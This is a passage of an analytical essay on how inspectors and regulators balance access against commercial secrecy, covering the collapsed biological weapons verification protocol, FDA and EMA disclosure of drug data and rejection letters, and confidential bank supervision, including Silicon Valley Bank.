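The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the trade association of the largest American drug makers, argued that its members had more to lose than chemical companies. Developing a medicine takes far more research than making a bulk chemical, and a single organism can contain much of the result. Tucker cites a valuation of more than $1 billion for the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that makes human insulin. Anyone who stole a living sample of such a microbe could grow more of it, so a swab could be worth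 as much as a set of blueprints. Ordinary details about a plant are also sensitive. Its total capacity can reveal the size of a product's market, and its equipment layout can show why it is more efficient than a rival's.

Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction* gave the most detailed reply in the summer of 2001. She chaired the biological weapons working group of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a non-profit organisation that supported the protocol. She pointed out that the draft required no confidential information in declarations, banned sampling during visits and let the host country control access. Drug companies already admitted inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration and from countries that imported their products. Chemical weapons inspectors could enter many of the same plants, since companies make most medicines by chemical synthesis.

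The comparison with drug inspections is only partly convincing, because a company that admits a drug inspector gets in return permission to sell something. The ban on sampling answers the fear of theft much better, since visitors who can't take samples can't carry off a microbe. But the ban also deprives them of the best evidence of what a fermentor contains.

PhRMA's second worry was reputation. A company falsely accused of making germ weapons might never fully recover its good name, and a PhRMA official, Gillian Woollett, feared that hostile states would request clarification visits as harassment or in retaliation for inspections of their own sites. Random selection removes much of this problem because it implies no accusation. A clarification visit is more awkward because it means that someone has questioned the declaration and that correspondence has not settled the matter.

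PhRMA also doubted that visits to declared sites would detect or deter violations, because a competent cheat could clean out a fermentor and show the visitors a vaccine plant. Rosenberg replied that experienced inspectors would judge whether a site's capabilities made sense for its stated purpose, rather than look for proof of a violation. Governments would then direct their intelligence services at the doubtful cases. She cited Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who argued that a commercial plant would be the ideal place to hide a weapons programme, but that a cheat would not risk using one that inspectors might visit. The programme would then have to operate at a secret site, which would be more complicated and more likely to be exposed.

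Iraq provides some evidence that inspectors can spot such inconsistencies. UN teams auditing records there found that the government could not account for 17 tons of imported culture medium, which is used to grow bacteria. However, the inspectors had far greater powers than any government would accept voluntarily, and they needed years of investigation.

PhRMA wanted inspections only after an alleged violation, and only if three-quarters of the new body's governing council voted for one, whereas the chemical treaty required a three-quarters vote to block one. PhRMA also wanted the inspected company to have the final say on what was proprietary, and therefore on what the inspectors would see. A company with that power could withhold the evidence inspectors needed to reach a finding.

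The two sides were closer than their public arguments suggest. Klotz and colleagues, from PhRMA and the FAS, supported annual declarations, challenge investigations and managed access during every visit in their joint paper. They wanted American law to let site managers, rather than government officials, decide what visitors could see, because managers know which information is secret and what other evidence would answer a visitor's question. Companies would approve the declarations about their own sites and comment on proposed inspectors, who would sign confidentiality agreements.

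This conceded a lot to industry, but hosts would still have to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in another way. The remaining disagreement was over visits made without an accusation. The FAS considered them essential, but PhRMA thought their value did not justify the risk to secrets and reputations.

### The visit to Pfizer

American drug companies had already had a bad experience with foreign inspectors. In September 1992, after evidence of the Soviet weapons programme emerged, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites. American and British teams went to Russia and complained that their hosts kept them out of suspicious areas. In February 1994, a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The State Department coordinated the visit poorly, and the industry became warier of international inspections in general.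 The three governments had abandoned the arrangement by 1996.

The visit was a poor test of the later protocol, which had its own rules and would have sent international staff instead of a rival government's delegation, but it gave companies a reason to doubt that Washington would protect them. For the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, American negotiators invited the chemical industry's trade association to advise them in 1978, and over several years the two sides built enough trust that the association supported the finished treaty without reservation. The White House largely left drug companies out of the biological talks. According to Tucker, it did not consult PhRMA before announcing a new American position in January 1998, and he warned that the resulting antagonism could prevent the Senate from approving a protocol.

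### How the visits became weaker

For the first three years of the talks, American agencies could not agree on a position. The National Security Council, the White House's foreign policy staff, wanted more intrusive inspections. The departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted less intrusive ones, to protect both military and business secrets, and PhRMA sided with them.

The less intrusive approach strongly influenced the text. Rosenberg blamed the United States for the ban on sampling during visits and for replacing managed access with host control. Under host control, a host that refuses access does not have to offer other evidence, so inspectors may leave with their questions unanswered. The purpose of the random visits also changed, from "confirming the accuracy of declarations" to "increasing confidence in the consistency of declarations", even though a false declaration can be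 consistent.

Other governments had also pushed for more secrecy. Pakistan wanted zones that inspectors could not enter, China and Russia wanted tighter limits on access, and Japan joined the United States in opposing random visits. But the American demands were especially influential because Washington's allies kept making concessions to win its support.

These changes protected companies' secrets but weakened verification. Without samples or a right to alternative evidence, four people on a two-day visit could probably confirm that a site looked like a vaccine plant, but they could not establish what its fermentors had contained the month before.

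American officials then complained that the draft protocol was too weak and missed relevant sites. Rosenberg called the complaint disingenuous, because the United States had asked for many of the weaknesses. It had also insisted on exemptions for biodefence laboratories and had recently opposed declaring any production plants except those making vaccines.

### Mahley's reasons and the answer from Bradford

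Ambassador Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, rejected the protocol in Geneva on 25 July 2001. His objections, recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), went well beyond the weaknesses that Washington had helped to create. He said American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these "would still not provide useful, accurate, or complete information".

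His main reason was that the chemical model did not fit biology. Only a limited number of plants make the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons, and their equipment is recognisable, so an undeclared plant is suspicious. But the United States alone had thousands, or tens of thousands, of sites relevant to germ weapons, and they kept changing. Governments would declare a nearly random selection of these sites, and inspectors would visit a random selection of the declared ones, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat.

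Mahley also argued that the protocol's safeguards could harm the companies using them. Business secrets in biology are so varied that a company would have to cover up a great deal and still could not be sure what visitors might infer from the rest. The covering up might look suspicious, and a competitor or hostile government could then make an accusation that the company could refute only by revealing its secrets or spending money, probably after the damage was done. This is a reasonable objection to managed access in general, though the first American chemical companies to host inspectors had reported no bad publicity.

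Finally, he said the protocol would endanger secrets in the American biodefence programme, the most extensive that any participant in the talks had described.

Pearson and colleagues answered the speech section by section. They said the draft aimed at the most relevant sites and had never tried to cover every site that could be misused. Surveys suggested that Canada would declare 30 to 50 facilities, Italy 40 and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. Pearson and colleagues also accused Mahley of comparing the protocol with perfect detection, when the real alternative was a treaty with no visits and only patchy voluntary declarations.

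They also quoted Mahley against himself. In September 2000, he had told Congress that chemical inspections had not compromised trade or military secrets, and that he was confident of achieving equal protection in biology. They listed eleven reports on practice visits, including trials in Germany, Switzerland, Spain and Iran, and said the trials had shown minimal risk to confidential information. The United States had not reported any trials.

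The Bradford paper is convincing on the safety of secrets but less so on the detection of violations. The practice visits took place at vaccine plants, drug factories and biodefence laboratories that presumably had no violations to hide, so the visits could not show whether visitors would catch one. A weak check may still be better than none, as the paper argued, but only if governments remember how weak it is. In *A Tough Call*, Steinbruner, Gallagher and Gunther took a middle position and expected the draft protocol to improve compliance among states that were already willing to comply.

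### Industry or government

More than 50 of the roughly 55 governments taking part had spoken in favour of finishing the protocol on the basis of Tóth's text. Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that most saw no point in continuing without the United States. The delegates could not agree on a final report because they were divided over whether it should blame Washington.

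Some critics blamed the drug industry. Asked about this on the day of the speech, Mahley said that lobbying had not decided the matter, though he acknowledged that the cost to drug companies was part of the assessment. In the U.S. State Department's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he also explained that the United States had considered the convention unverifiable since 1991. Other evidence supports his denial, though an official could be expected to deny giving in to lobbyists.

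PhRMA had endorsed declarations and challenge investigations, and industry groups took no public position on Tóth's text. Drug companies in Europe, often parts of the same multinationals, worked with governments that supported the protocol. If commercial secrecy had been decisive, European governments would probably have been nearly as reluctant as the American one.

Biodefence is a more plausible reason for the difference. The Pentagon and the CIA were conducting secret research that inspections might have exposed. In September 2001, The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts. Both agencies described the work as defensive, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed. Rosenberg thought that officials had encouraged industry's complaints and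 used them to avoid stating their own concerns. But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because other countries with biodefence programmes accepted the draft.

The change of president may also have mattered. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion, but Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, said it would have embraced the protocol. Rosenberg attributed the rejection to the Bush administration's general dislike of arms treaties. Ward (2004) defended the rejection and blamed the 1994 negotiating mandate, which he considered badly flawed. He thought the United States and its allies would eventually have had to abandon the talks or accept a text that seriously harmed the convention.

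Industry helped weaken the visits, and the weaker visits added to doubts in Washington, but the government still bears most of the responsibility for the rejection. Any industry can be expected to resist regulation, and officials have to decide how far to put its interests ahead of security. A 1999 law required them to run trial inspections, which could have shown which secrets were really at risk. Neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration ran them, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a study by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

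Fourteen experts with long careers in the drug and biotechnology industries designed their own inspection for the study. It would last five days and include interviews, a review of cross-referenced records and a sample of the final product. Companies could black out confidential data unrelated to the treaty. The experts thought skilled inspectors could tell a legitimate plant from a disguised weapons plant, and they proposed trials to test this, starting with ordinary manufacturing plants. Their inspection was much more intrusive than the visits Mahley had rejected as a threat to business secrets, but they did not speak for PhRMA.

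### Verification since 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate in 2026. The 1994 negotiating mandate has no time limit, as the editorial *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* pointed out after the American withdrawal, but governments have not resumed the talks. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted in December 2009 that President Obama's strategy for biological threats also left out a verification protocol.

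In 2022, the treaty's members set up a working group on subjects including compliance and verification. Dando and Whitby (2025), who had worked to strengthen the treaty in the 1990s, thought rapid progress on legally binding measures was unlikely given the international situation. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. He did not say what information the system would use or how it would get that information from drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

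## Full disclosure to the drug regulator under a duty of secrecy

The drug companies that resisted two-day visits from weapons inspectors tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) far more than those inspectors could have learned. An application to sell a new drug must contain full reports of the company's studies, a complete list of ingredients, and a full description of how the company will make the drug. The FDA can't approve a drug without this information, so a company that hides its process can't sell the drug. The FDA can also ask for samples.

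A drug company that withholds data hurts its own application, because the FDA can refuse approval if a toxicity study is missing. Inspectors at a chemical plant, by contrast, have to argue for a look under a covered pipe and may leave without an answer. Drug regulators have little use for shrouds or blinded instruments, because the law gives them access to confidential data and forbids them to pass it on.

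### The duty of secrecy

Section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act protects trade secrets about methods or processes when they are acquired through the Act's approval and inspection powers. It is a crime to use such a secret for personal advantage, or to reveal it to anyone except the health department or courts hearing cases under the Act. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or three years for a repeat offender or someone who intended to defraud.

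Companies submit more than methods and processes. The FDA's rule on public records, *Trade secrets and commercial or financial information which is privileged or confidential* (2012) in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines trade secrets as narrowly as the federal court in Washington does, so trial results and marketing plans usually don't qualify. The rule instead protects them as confidential commercial information, which the law firm Finnegan (2022), quoting the rule, describes as valuable business data "of a type customarily held in strict confidence". The Trade Secrets Act, a general law on federal employees, also covers much of this information. Officials convicted under the Act must lose their jobs and can go to prison.

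A company can't use the Trade Secrets Act to sue the official, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). It can ask a court to block a planned release, but only if it hears about the release in time.

The FDA can also lawfully share secrets outside the agency. Under a provision published on GovInfo, the health secretary may share them with a foreign government after certifying that the government has the authority and a demonstrated ability to protect them. The FDA has less scope to withhold secrets from Congress. Pink Sheet's *FDA's Ability to Protect Trade Secrets from Congress Is Constrained*, an old report from a drug industry newsletter, describes how FDA officials angered one congressman by editing companies' scientific data before handing it over. The Act now states that section 301(j) does not authorise withholding information from Congress.

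The FDA's powers are narrower when its inspectors visit a factory. Section 704 lets them examine the equipment, materials, records and processes that bear on whether a prescription drug meets the law. It excludes financial data, prices, sales data other than shipment records, and most personnel files. It also excludes research data, except data on new drugs and some other products for which the FDA's rules require reporting.

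Most of these exclusions don't hinder inspectors, who can judge whether a pill is contaminated without knowing its profit margin. The exceptions are sensible too, since shipment records show where a bad batch went and staff qualifications show whether the person running a test knows how to do it. A company's payments to the doctors who run its trials can affect the evidence, but a separate rule requires applicants to disclose those payments or certify that there were none.

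### Drug master files

A drug maker often buys its active ingredient from another company. That supplier may guard its recipe from customers as carefully as from rivals, since a customer who learned it could make the ingredient itself. But the FDA must know how the supplier makes the ingredient before it can judge the finished drug. The supplier can give the FDA this information without revealing it to the drug maker through a drug master file, a confidential submission covered by a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014).

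A supplier that makes the active ingredient in a blood pressure pill can send the FDA a file describing its process, facilities and quality-control tests. The FDA gives the file a number but does not approve or reject it, and ordinarily reads it only when an application depends on it. No law requires a supplier to submit a file, and FDA staff can't access one without a letter of authorization, according to slides by Johnson (2026), a supervisor at the agency.

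The supplier writes that letter when it finds a customer, and the customer includes a copy in its application. FDA's *Guideline for Drug Master Files* defines the letter as the holder's written permission for the FDA to consult the file in support of another person's submission. Under the rule that FindLaw's *Drug master files* reproduces, the supplier must list every company it has authorised and identify, by volume and page number, the information each may rely on. The supplier can also restrict a customer to a particular drug.

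An FDA reviewer then reads the supplier's file alongside the customer's application. If the reviewer finds a problem in the file, the FDA sends the details to the supplier and tells the customer only the general subject of the problem. The customer's permission to rely on the file does not include permission to read it. If the supplier later changes its process, it must notify the companies that rely on the file.

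The arrangement lets a drug maker rely on evidence it can't read, because both it and the supplier trust the FDA to read it. The supplier can sell to several competing drug makers without giving any of them its recipe, and the FDA still sees the whole process. This reconciles secrecy with inspection more fully than managed access does, because the inspector doesn't have to give up any information.

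The customer is at a disadvantage because it is responsible for the safety of its pills but may not know how the supplier made their main ingredient. A defect in the file can delay the customer's application, and the customer can't fix the defect or find out exactly what it is. The customer can test the ingredient, but ordinary tests are designed to detect expected impurities, and the recipe is the best guide to which impurities to expect.

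In 2018, a customer of the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai noticed an unexplained signal while testing valsartan, an ingredient in blood pressure pills. The signal came from NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The manufacturer had changed its process several years earlier to improve yield and cut costs, and the new chemistry could produce NDMA. The FDA said afterwards that neither regulators nor the industry had fully understood how this could happen. Secrecy did not cause the mistake, but when only the manufacturer and the regulator can read the full recipe, other chemists cannot easily catch what they miss.

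### The Tamiflu trial reports

Secrecy towards the public causes a bigger problem, because people other than the regulator also have to make decisions about a drug. In the 2000s, governments stockpiled Roche's influenza drug Tamiflu in case of a pandemic. Britain alone spent £424 million on it. Governments bought it partly because they believed it prevented serious complications and kept people out of hospital. That belief rested heavily on a 2003 analysis that pooled ten company-sponsored trials, eight of which had never appeared in a journal.

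Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on the same analysis. In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that its reviewers had not seen the unpublished trials. When the reviewers asked Roche for the data, the company offered it on the condition that they sign a confidentiality agreement and keep the agreement itself secret. They declined because a review is of little use to readers who can't check it.

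The reviewers, led by Tom Jefferson, stopped relying on journal articles and asked for the clinical study reports, the detailed accounts of trials that companies write for regulators. A report can run to thousands of pages, while an article on the same trial may take up ten. EMA, the EU's drug regulator, released some of the reports in 2011. Roche gave the reviewers the full reports in 2013, after a long public campaign by the reviewers and the medical journal BMJ.

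Their 2014 review found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 and caused more nausea and vomiting, but it found no convincing evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions. However, a 2015 analysis in The Lancet, by a group with a grant from Roche, concentrated on patients with confirmed influenza and found fewer admissions among those who took the drug. The release of the reports allowed people outside Roche and the regulators to debate the drug's effects, though it didn't settle the disagreement.

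The FDA had been cautious from the start. The American label stated that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications, although other health authorities, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, made stronger claims. The regulator had reached its own finding despite the secrecy. But the FDA only had to decide whether the drug was safe and effective enough to sell. A health ministry had to decide whether it was worth hundreds of millions of pounds, without having read the confidential reports that contained the evidence.

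### Europe opens the reports

EMA began releasing clinical study reports on request in late 2010, under the EU's law on public access to documents. Companies as well as researchers requested them. The Belgian company UCB asked for reports on Humira, AbbVie's arthritis drug, and Boehringer Ingelheim asked for reports on a lung drug made by InterMune, a smaller American company. AbbVie and InterMune sued EMA in 2013 to stop the releases. The two companies' fear of rivals was evidently not just an excuse, since rivals had made the requests.

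In April 2013, a judge temporarily blocked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) from releasing study reports submitted by AbbVie and InterMune. The EU's highest court overturned the orders that November and sent the matter back. AbbVie withdrew its case in April 2014 after EMA accepted a redacted version of its reports, and InterMune later dropped its case too. The courts had still not decided whether a study report was confidential in principle.

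Meanwhile, EMA had decided to publish reports without waiting for requests. Its Policy 0070, adopted in October 2014, covers applications submitted from January 2015 onwards. A company proposes redactions and must justify each one, but EMA makes the final decision. Readers must accept terms that forbid them to use the reports to support their own application to sell a drug.

EMA released about 1.3 million pages in the first year of publication, which began in October 2016. It accepted roughly a quarter of the redactions that companies proposed on commercial grounds, and only about 0.01% of the pages contained such redactions. Much of what companies had considered too sensitive to publish evidently did not meet EMA's definition of commercially confidential information when they had to justify withholding it. EMA is not a neutral judge of its own policy, but the companies could have challenged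 its decisions in court.

EMA suspended most publication under the policy in 2018 because Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It later made an exception for COVID-19 medicines, and resumed other publication in stages from September 2023. The policy still doesn't cover individual patients' data, which researchers need to redo an analysis from the beginning.

The EU Court of Justice settled the legal question in January 2020, in two cases about releasing documents on request. PTC Therapeutics wanted to withhold a study report on its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Intervet, an animal health company, wanted to withhold toxicology reports on a flea and tick treatment. Both argued that such reports should be presumed confidential as a class. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, an adviser to the court, had recommended that presumption.

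The court rejected it. A company that wants to keep a passage secret must explain specifically how its release would harm the company's interests, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. EMA could therefore release the reports with the limited redactions it had already made. Companies can still protect secrets under the rulings, but they can no longer keep a whole report confidential just because part of it is sensitive.

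### When disclosure takes property

American companies can also invoke the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, because a trade secret can lose its value once it becomes public. The Supreme Court considered this argument in the pesticide case *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A 1978 law allowed the EPA to publish much of this data and to consider it when judging rivals' applications. The court agreed that Monsanto's trade secrets were property, but held that disclosure was a taking only if it defeated a reasonable expectation of secrecy. That expectation depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data.

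Before October 1972, the pesticide law contained no promise of confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim for data from that period. From then until September 1978, the law explicitly protected anything an applicant had marked as a trade secret. If the EPA disclosed that data, or used it for a rival in a way the old law did not allow, it might owe compensation. After September 1978, Monsanto knew that disclosure was one of the conditions for permission to sell its products, so if it chose to submit its data on those terms, the government would not be taking its property.

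The decision gives governments broad power to make disclosure a condition of future licences, provided they announce the terms first. A regulator may have to pay compensation, however, if it breaks a promise about data it already holds. The court left the EPA free to disclose the older data and held that Monsanto's remedy was to claim compensation afterwards.

In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the US Supreme Court refused to apply the reasoning in *Monsanto* to raisins, because permission to sell ordinary produce is not a special benefit that a government can trade for someone's property. The *Monsanto* argument is therefore safest for dangerous products that people already need a licence to sell.

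In return for companies' data, Congress's 1978 law also gave the first applicant for a new pesticide ingredient exclusive use of its data for ten years. For the next five years, a rival could rely on the data only if it offered to pay. According to FindLaw's text, the law still generally protects trade secrets and provides for applicants to mark them and submit them separately.

### The FDA publishes its rejections

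If the FDA cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. The company can often fix the problems and apply again. For decades the FDA kept letters about unapproved drugs secret. Before approval, its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) barred it from revealing even that an application existed, unless that was already public. Companies could largely choose how to describe a rejection to patients and investors.

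In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons the agency had given, or about 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, an October 2026 column by Josh Morrison, who runs the advocacy group 1Day Sooner. That count weights minor and fatal faults equally, so it may exaggerate how much investors were misled. It is harder to excuse that, when the FDA called for a new trial of safety or efficacy, companies left this out about 40% of the time, as the agency noted when it began publishing letters in July 2025.

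The first release contained about 200 letters, all for drugs that the agency had since approved. FDA Law Blog's *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (2025) pointed out that most of these letters were already public. The larger change came that September, when the agency released 89 more, including letters about drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish new ones promptly after sending them.

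The FDA said it would redact trade secrets, confidential commercial information and private personal information from the rejection letters, but leave in the companies' names. Reporters considered the redactions heavy, and BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* also found that many letters covered rejections that companies had already announced.

At least one company thought the agency had removed too little. In April 2026, the law firm Covington & Burling filed a petition for an unnamed drug maker, asking the FDA to warn companies and let them object before it published their letters. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) describes the firm's own count, in which at least 36 of 127 letters about unapproved applications had revealed an application that nobody had publicly acknowledged. The FDA had left substantive criticisms unredacted in almost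 half the letters, and in four of them the firm identified detailed clinical information that it considered highly sensitive.

The petition's strongest point concerns the 36 applications, because revealing them appears to break the FDA's own rule, whatever the benefits. Its complaint about the criticisms is weaker, because they are the reason for publishing the letters. Without them, readers would learn only that the FDA had turned down the application.

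The petition also argued that releasing a trade secret would be an unconstitutional taking, though it did not accuse the agency of releasing one. Under *Monsanto*, a company that applied while the FDA's rules promised secrecy has a better claim than one that applies after the rules change. According to CSPI (2026), an American consumer group, the FDA had previously said it would need to change its regulations before releasing the letters.

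The FDA stopped publishing drug rejection letters after the petition arrived. It confirmed the pause in July 2026, then posted 14 more letters within days, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026). Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed the policy, had asked Congress in April for explicit authority to release the letters, but he has since left. The FDA also planned a rule that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. The agency expected the rule to help future applicants avoid the same deficiencies as earlier ones, according to *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

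FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), published on 2 October, put complete response letters first in the agency's plans for greater openness. Six weeks later, Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported that the agency seemed to have again stopped publishing them. American policy on the letters therefore remains unsettled at the end of 2026, while European companies have had a clear ruling on study reports for almost seven years.

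### Free-riding and hidden harms

Industry's main argument against publication is that rivals can profit from research they didn't pay for. A company may spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a trial, then learn that the FDA considers its main measure of success inadequate. A competitor that reads the rejection letter learns this without running the trial. The FDA advertised its releases as a way for developers to avoid "blind alleys", and the Covington petition treated this as an admission that the releases help competitors. Fewer companies may be willing to enter a new field first if later entrants can use their findings without sharing the expense.

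The petition added that a rejection letter presents only the regulator's side. Bad publicity could frighten away investors and lead a company to abandon a drug it could have fixed. When the FDA published a letter to the biotechnology company Capricor, the company complained that it had received no warning and that the agency had misinterpreted its efficacy data, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). Such complaints support publishing a company's reply next to the letter more than they support withholding both.

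Researchers reply that secrecy hides harms. In 2001, a journal article on Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, presented the drug as effective and generally well tolerated. Independent researchers reanalysed the trial in 2015 using the company's study reports and patient records. They found that the drug had worked no better than a placebo and that more of the patients taking it had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, neither of which doctors could have learned from the article alone.

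Secrecy about failures can also harm people who volunteer for later trials. If one company learns that a type of drug damages the liver and keeps quiet, another may give a similar drug to new volunteers. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes proposals from researchers who regard non-approvals as a source of knowledge for this reason. Patients would want the second company to learn from the first company's failure, although industry calls this free-riding.

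The law can prevent some free-riding without secrecy. A rival can copy a company's data into its own application, or learn from the data to design a better trial. Exclusive rights prevent the copying. In the EU, a generic manufacturer can't rely on the original company's data for eight years, even if the data is public. Exclusivity doesn't stop rivals from learning, and it offers no protection in countries that don't recognise it.

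Nobody has shown how much this learning discourages research. The petition gives examples of sensitive passages but no estimate of lost investment. Some companies have adapted quickly. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports that Disc Medicine published its own rejection letter in February 2026, and that its chief executive told investors he was proud to be part of the new openness. One company's enthusiasm is weak evidence, especially since it expected the FDA to publish the letter anyway.

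The case for secrecy is much stronger for manufacturing methods than for trial results. A patient gains almost nothing from knowing the temperature of a reactor, and the FDA can check it on the patient's behalf. Trial results affect decisions that the FDA doesn't make, such as which of two approved drugs to prescribe. Bank supervisors keep even their conclusions secret because disclosing them could start a run on a bank, but no comparable danger justifies hiding a drug's side effects.

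Separating clinical findings from manufacturing details takes work, because a single FDA letter declining to approve a drug may discuss a failed trial on one page and a contaminated production line on the next. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, had supported publishing these letters but decided against it. He later wrote that the agency lacked the staff to redact them, and that industry's objections had never been the obstacle. EMA reduces this burden by making companies propose and justify their own redactions, and some AI laws also let developers make the first redactions. The regulator still has to check whether the redacted passages are really secrets.

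## Resident examiners and secret reports in financial supervision

Bank supervisors see more of a company than weapons inspectors do, but they tell the public less about what they find than drug regulators do. A national bank can't publish a critical report from its examiners, because current OCC rules treat the report as government property even when it is in the bank's own files, whereas a drug company is free to publish a rejection letter from the FDA.

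### Examiners inside the bank

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The OCC oversees national banks, the Federal Reserve oversees bank holding companies and some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, oversees most of the other state-chartered banks. Examiners typically visit a small bank every 12 or 18 months. At the largest banks, resident examiners work on site all year. Anthropic, an AI company, has compared the outside evaluators it hosts to these resident examiners.

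By law, OCC examiners may investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They read loan files, board minutes and internal risk reports, and talk to the people who wrote them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, examiners evaluate a bank's activities, risk management and financial condition, and supervisors use the results to assign confidential ratings. When examiners find a weakness, they send the bank a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is more serious. If the bank doesn't fix the problem, supervisors can issue a formal order, fine the bank or limit its growth.

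Examiners can even read the advice a bank gets from its lawyers. A company that shows such advice to an outsider normally risks losing its privilege, the right to withhold the advice from everyone else. If a bank gave an examiner a memo from its lawyers concluding that some of its fees were probably illegal, customers who later sued the bank could argue that it had given up its privilege. Congress ruled out that argument in 2006 with 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), under which giving a document to a bank supervisor does not waive the privilege against anyone else.

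JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* points out that bank regulators can therefore interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full, while privilege usually constrains investigators from the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This is a good arrangement because the examiner can read the memo and the bank keeps its protection in court. The bank still takes a risk, because the supervisor can act on what it learns from the memo.

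Resident examiners can still overlook gaps in what a bank reports. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives while about 65 OCC examiners worked on site. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted data on the trading unit from some routine reports, and that the OCC had failed to notice. The examiners had the power to demand the data but did not know it was missing.

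### Secrets that belong to the supervisor

Confidential supervisory information is the material that supervision produces. Dailey, writing for bank directors, includes examiners' reports and ratings, unpublished enforcement actions, and a bank's own papers about its dealings with supervisors. A memo about how to answer an examiner is covered, but a loan file does not normally become confidential supervisory information just because an examiner has read it.

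Agency rules restrict who may see this information, and the bank examination privilege protects much of it in court. The privilege lets a supervisor withhold its opinions and recommendations, along with the bank's replies, from people suing the bank. It belongs to the supervisor, so the bank cannot waive it. It doesn't cover plain facts, so a shareholder's lawyer might obtain the size of a bad loan but not the examiner's view of the manager who approved it. A judge can override the privilege if the need for the evidence is great enough.

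The criminal statute reproduced in PocketLaw's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report* also protects the bank's customers, making it an offence for an examiner to reveal borrowers' names or the collateral for their loans without permission.

Supervisors give two main reasons for keeping their findings secret. The OCC (2026) argued in August that supervision depends on candid exchange, and that banks would become wary of sharing problems if the public might learn of them. Examiners might also soften their criticism. The second reason is that bad news could drive away customers and investors and lead to a run. A bank lends out most of its deposits and can't recall the loans overnight, so even a sound bank may run out of cash if a fifth of its depositors rush to withdraw their money on the same day. Publishing a fixable problem could therefore destroy the bank before it could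 fix it.

Publishing bad news about a bank can cause a run, but it is much safer when there is a credible plan to rescue the bank. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve published stress test results for 19 large banks and announced that ten of them needed a total of $75 billion more capital. The announcement helped calm investors, partly because the government had promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise.

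Secrecy makes a bank harder to judge for people who buy its shares or deposit more than the insured limit. They can read the bank's accounts and any final enforcement orders, which supervisors generally have to publish, but not the warnings that come before an order. The bank can't show them its rating either. Outsiders also have trouble judging the supervisors, because they usually learn what examiners knew only after a bank has failed.

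### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to more than $211 billion at the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed the bank.

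The Federal Reserve (2023), the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own performance seven weeks later. According to the review, supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and when they found weaknesses, they did too little to make the bank fix them. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks.

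In November 2021, examiners sent the bank six findings about how it planned for sudden withdrawals, but they continued to rate its liquidity as satisfactory. They lowered its management rating in the summer of 2022. In November 2022, they issued a finding about how it modelled the effect of rising interest rates, and they were planning another downgrade when the bank collapsed.

The examiners had enough access to find serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank, so commercial secrecy did not defeat the inspection. But supervisors then "failed to take forceful enough action", according to Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*). Because the findings were secret, nobody outside could press the bank or its supervisors to act on them.

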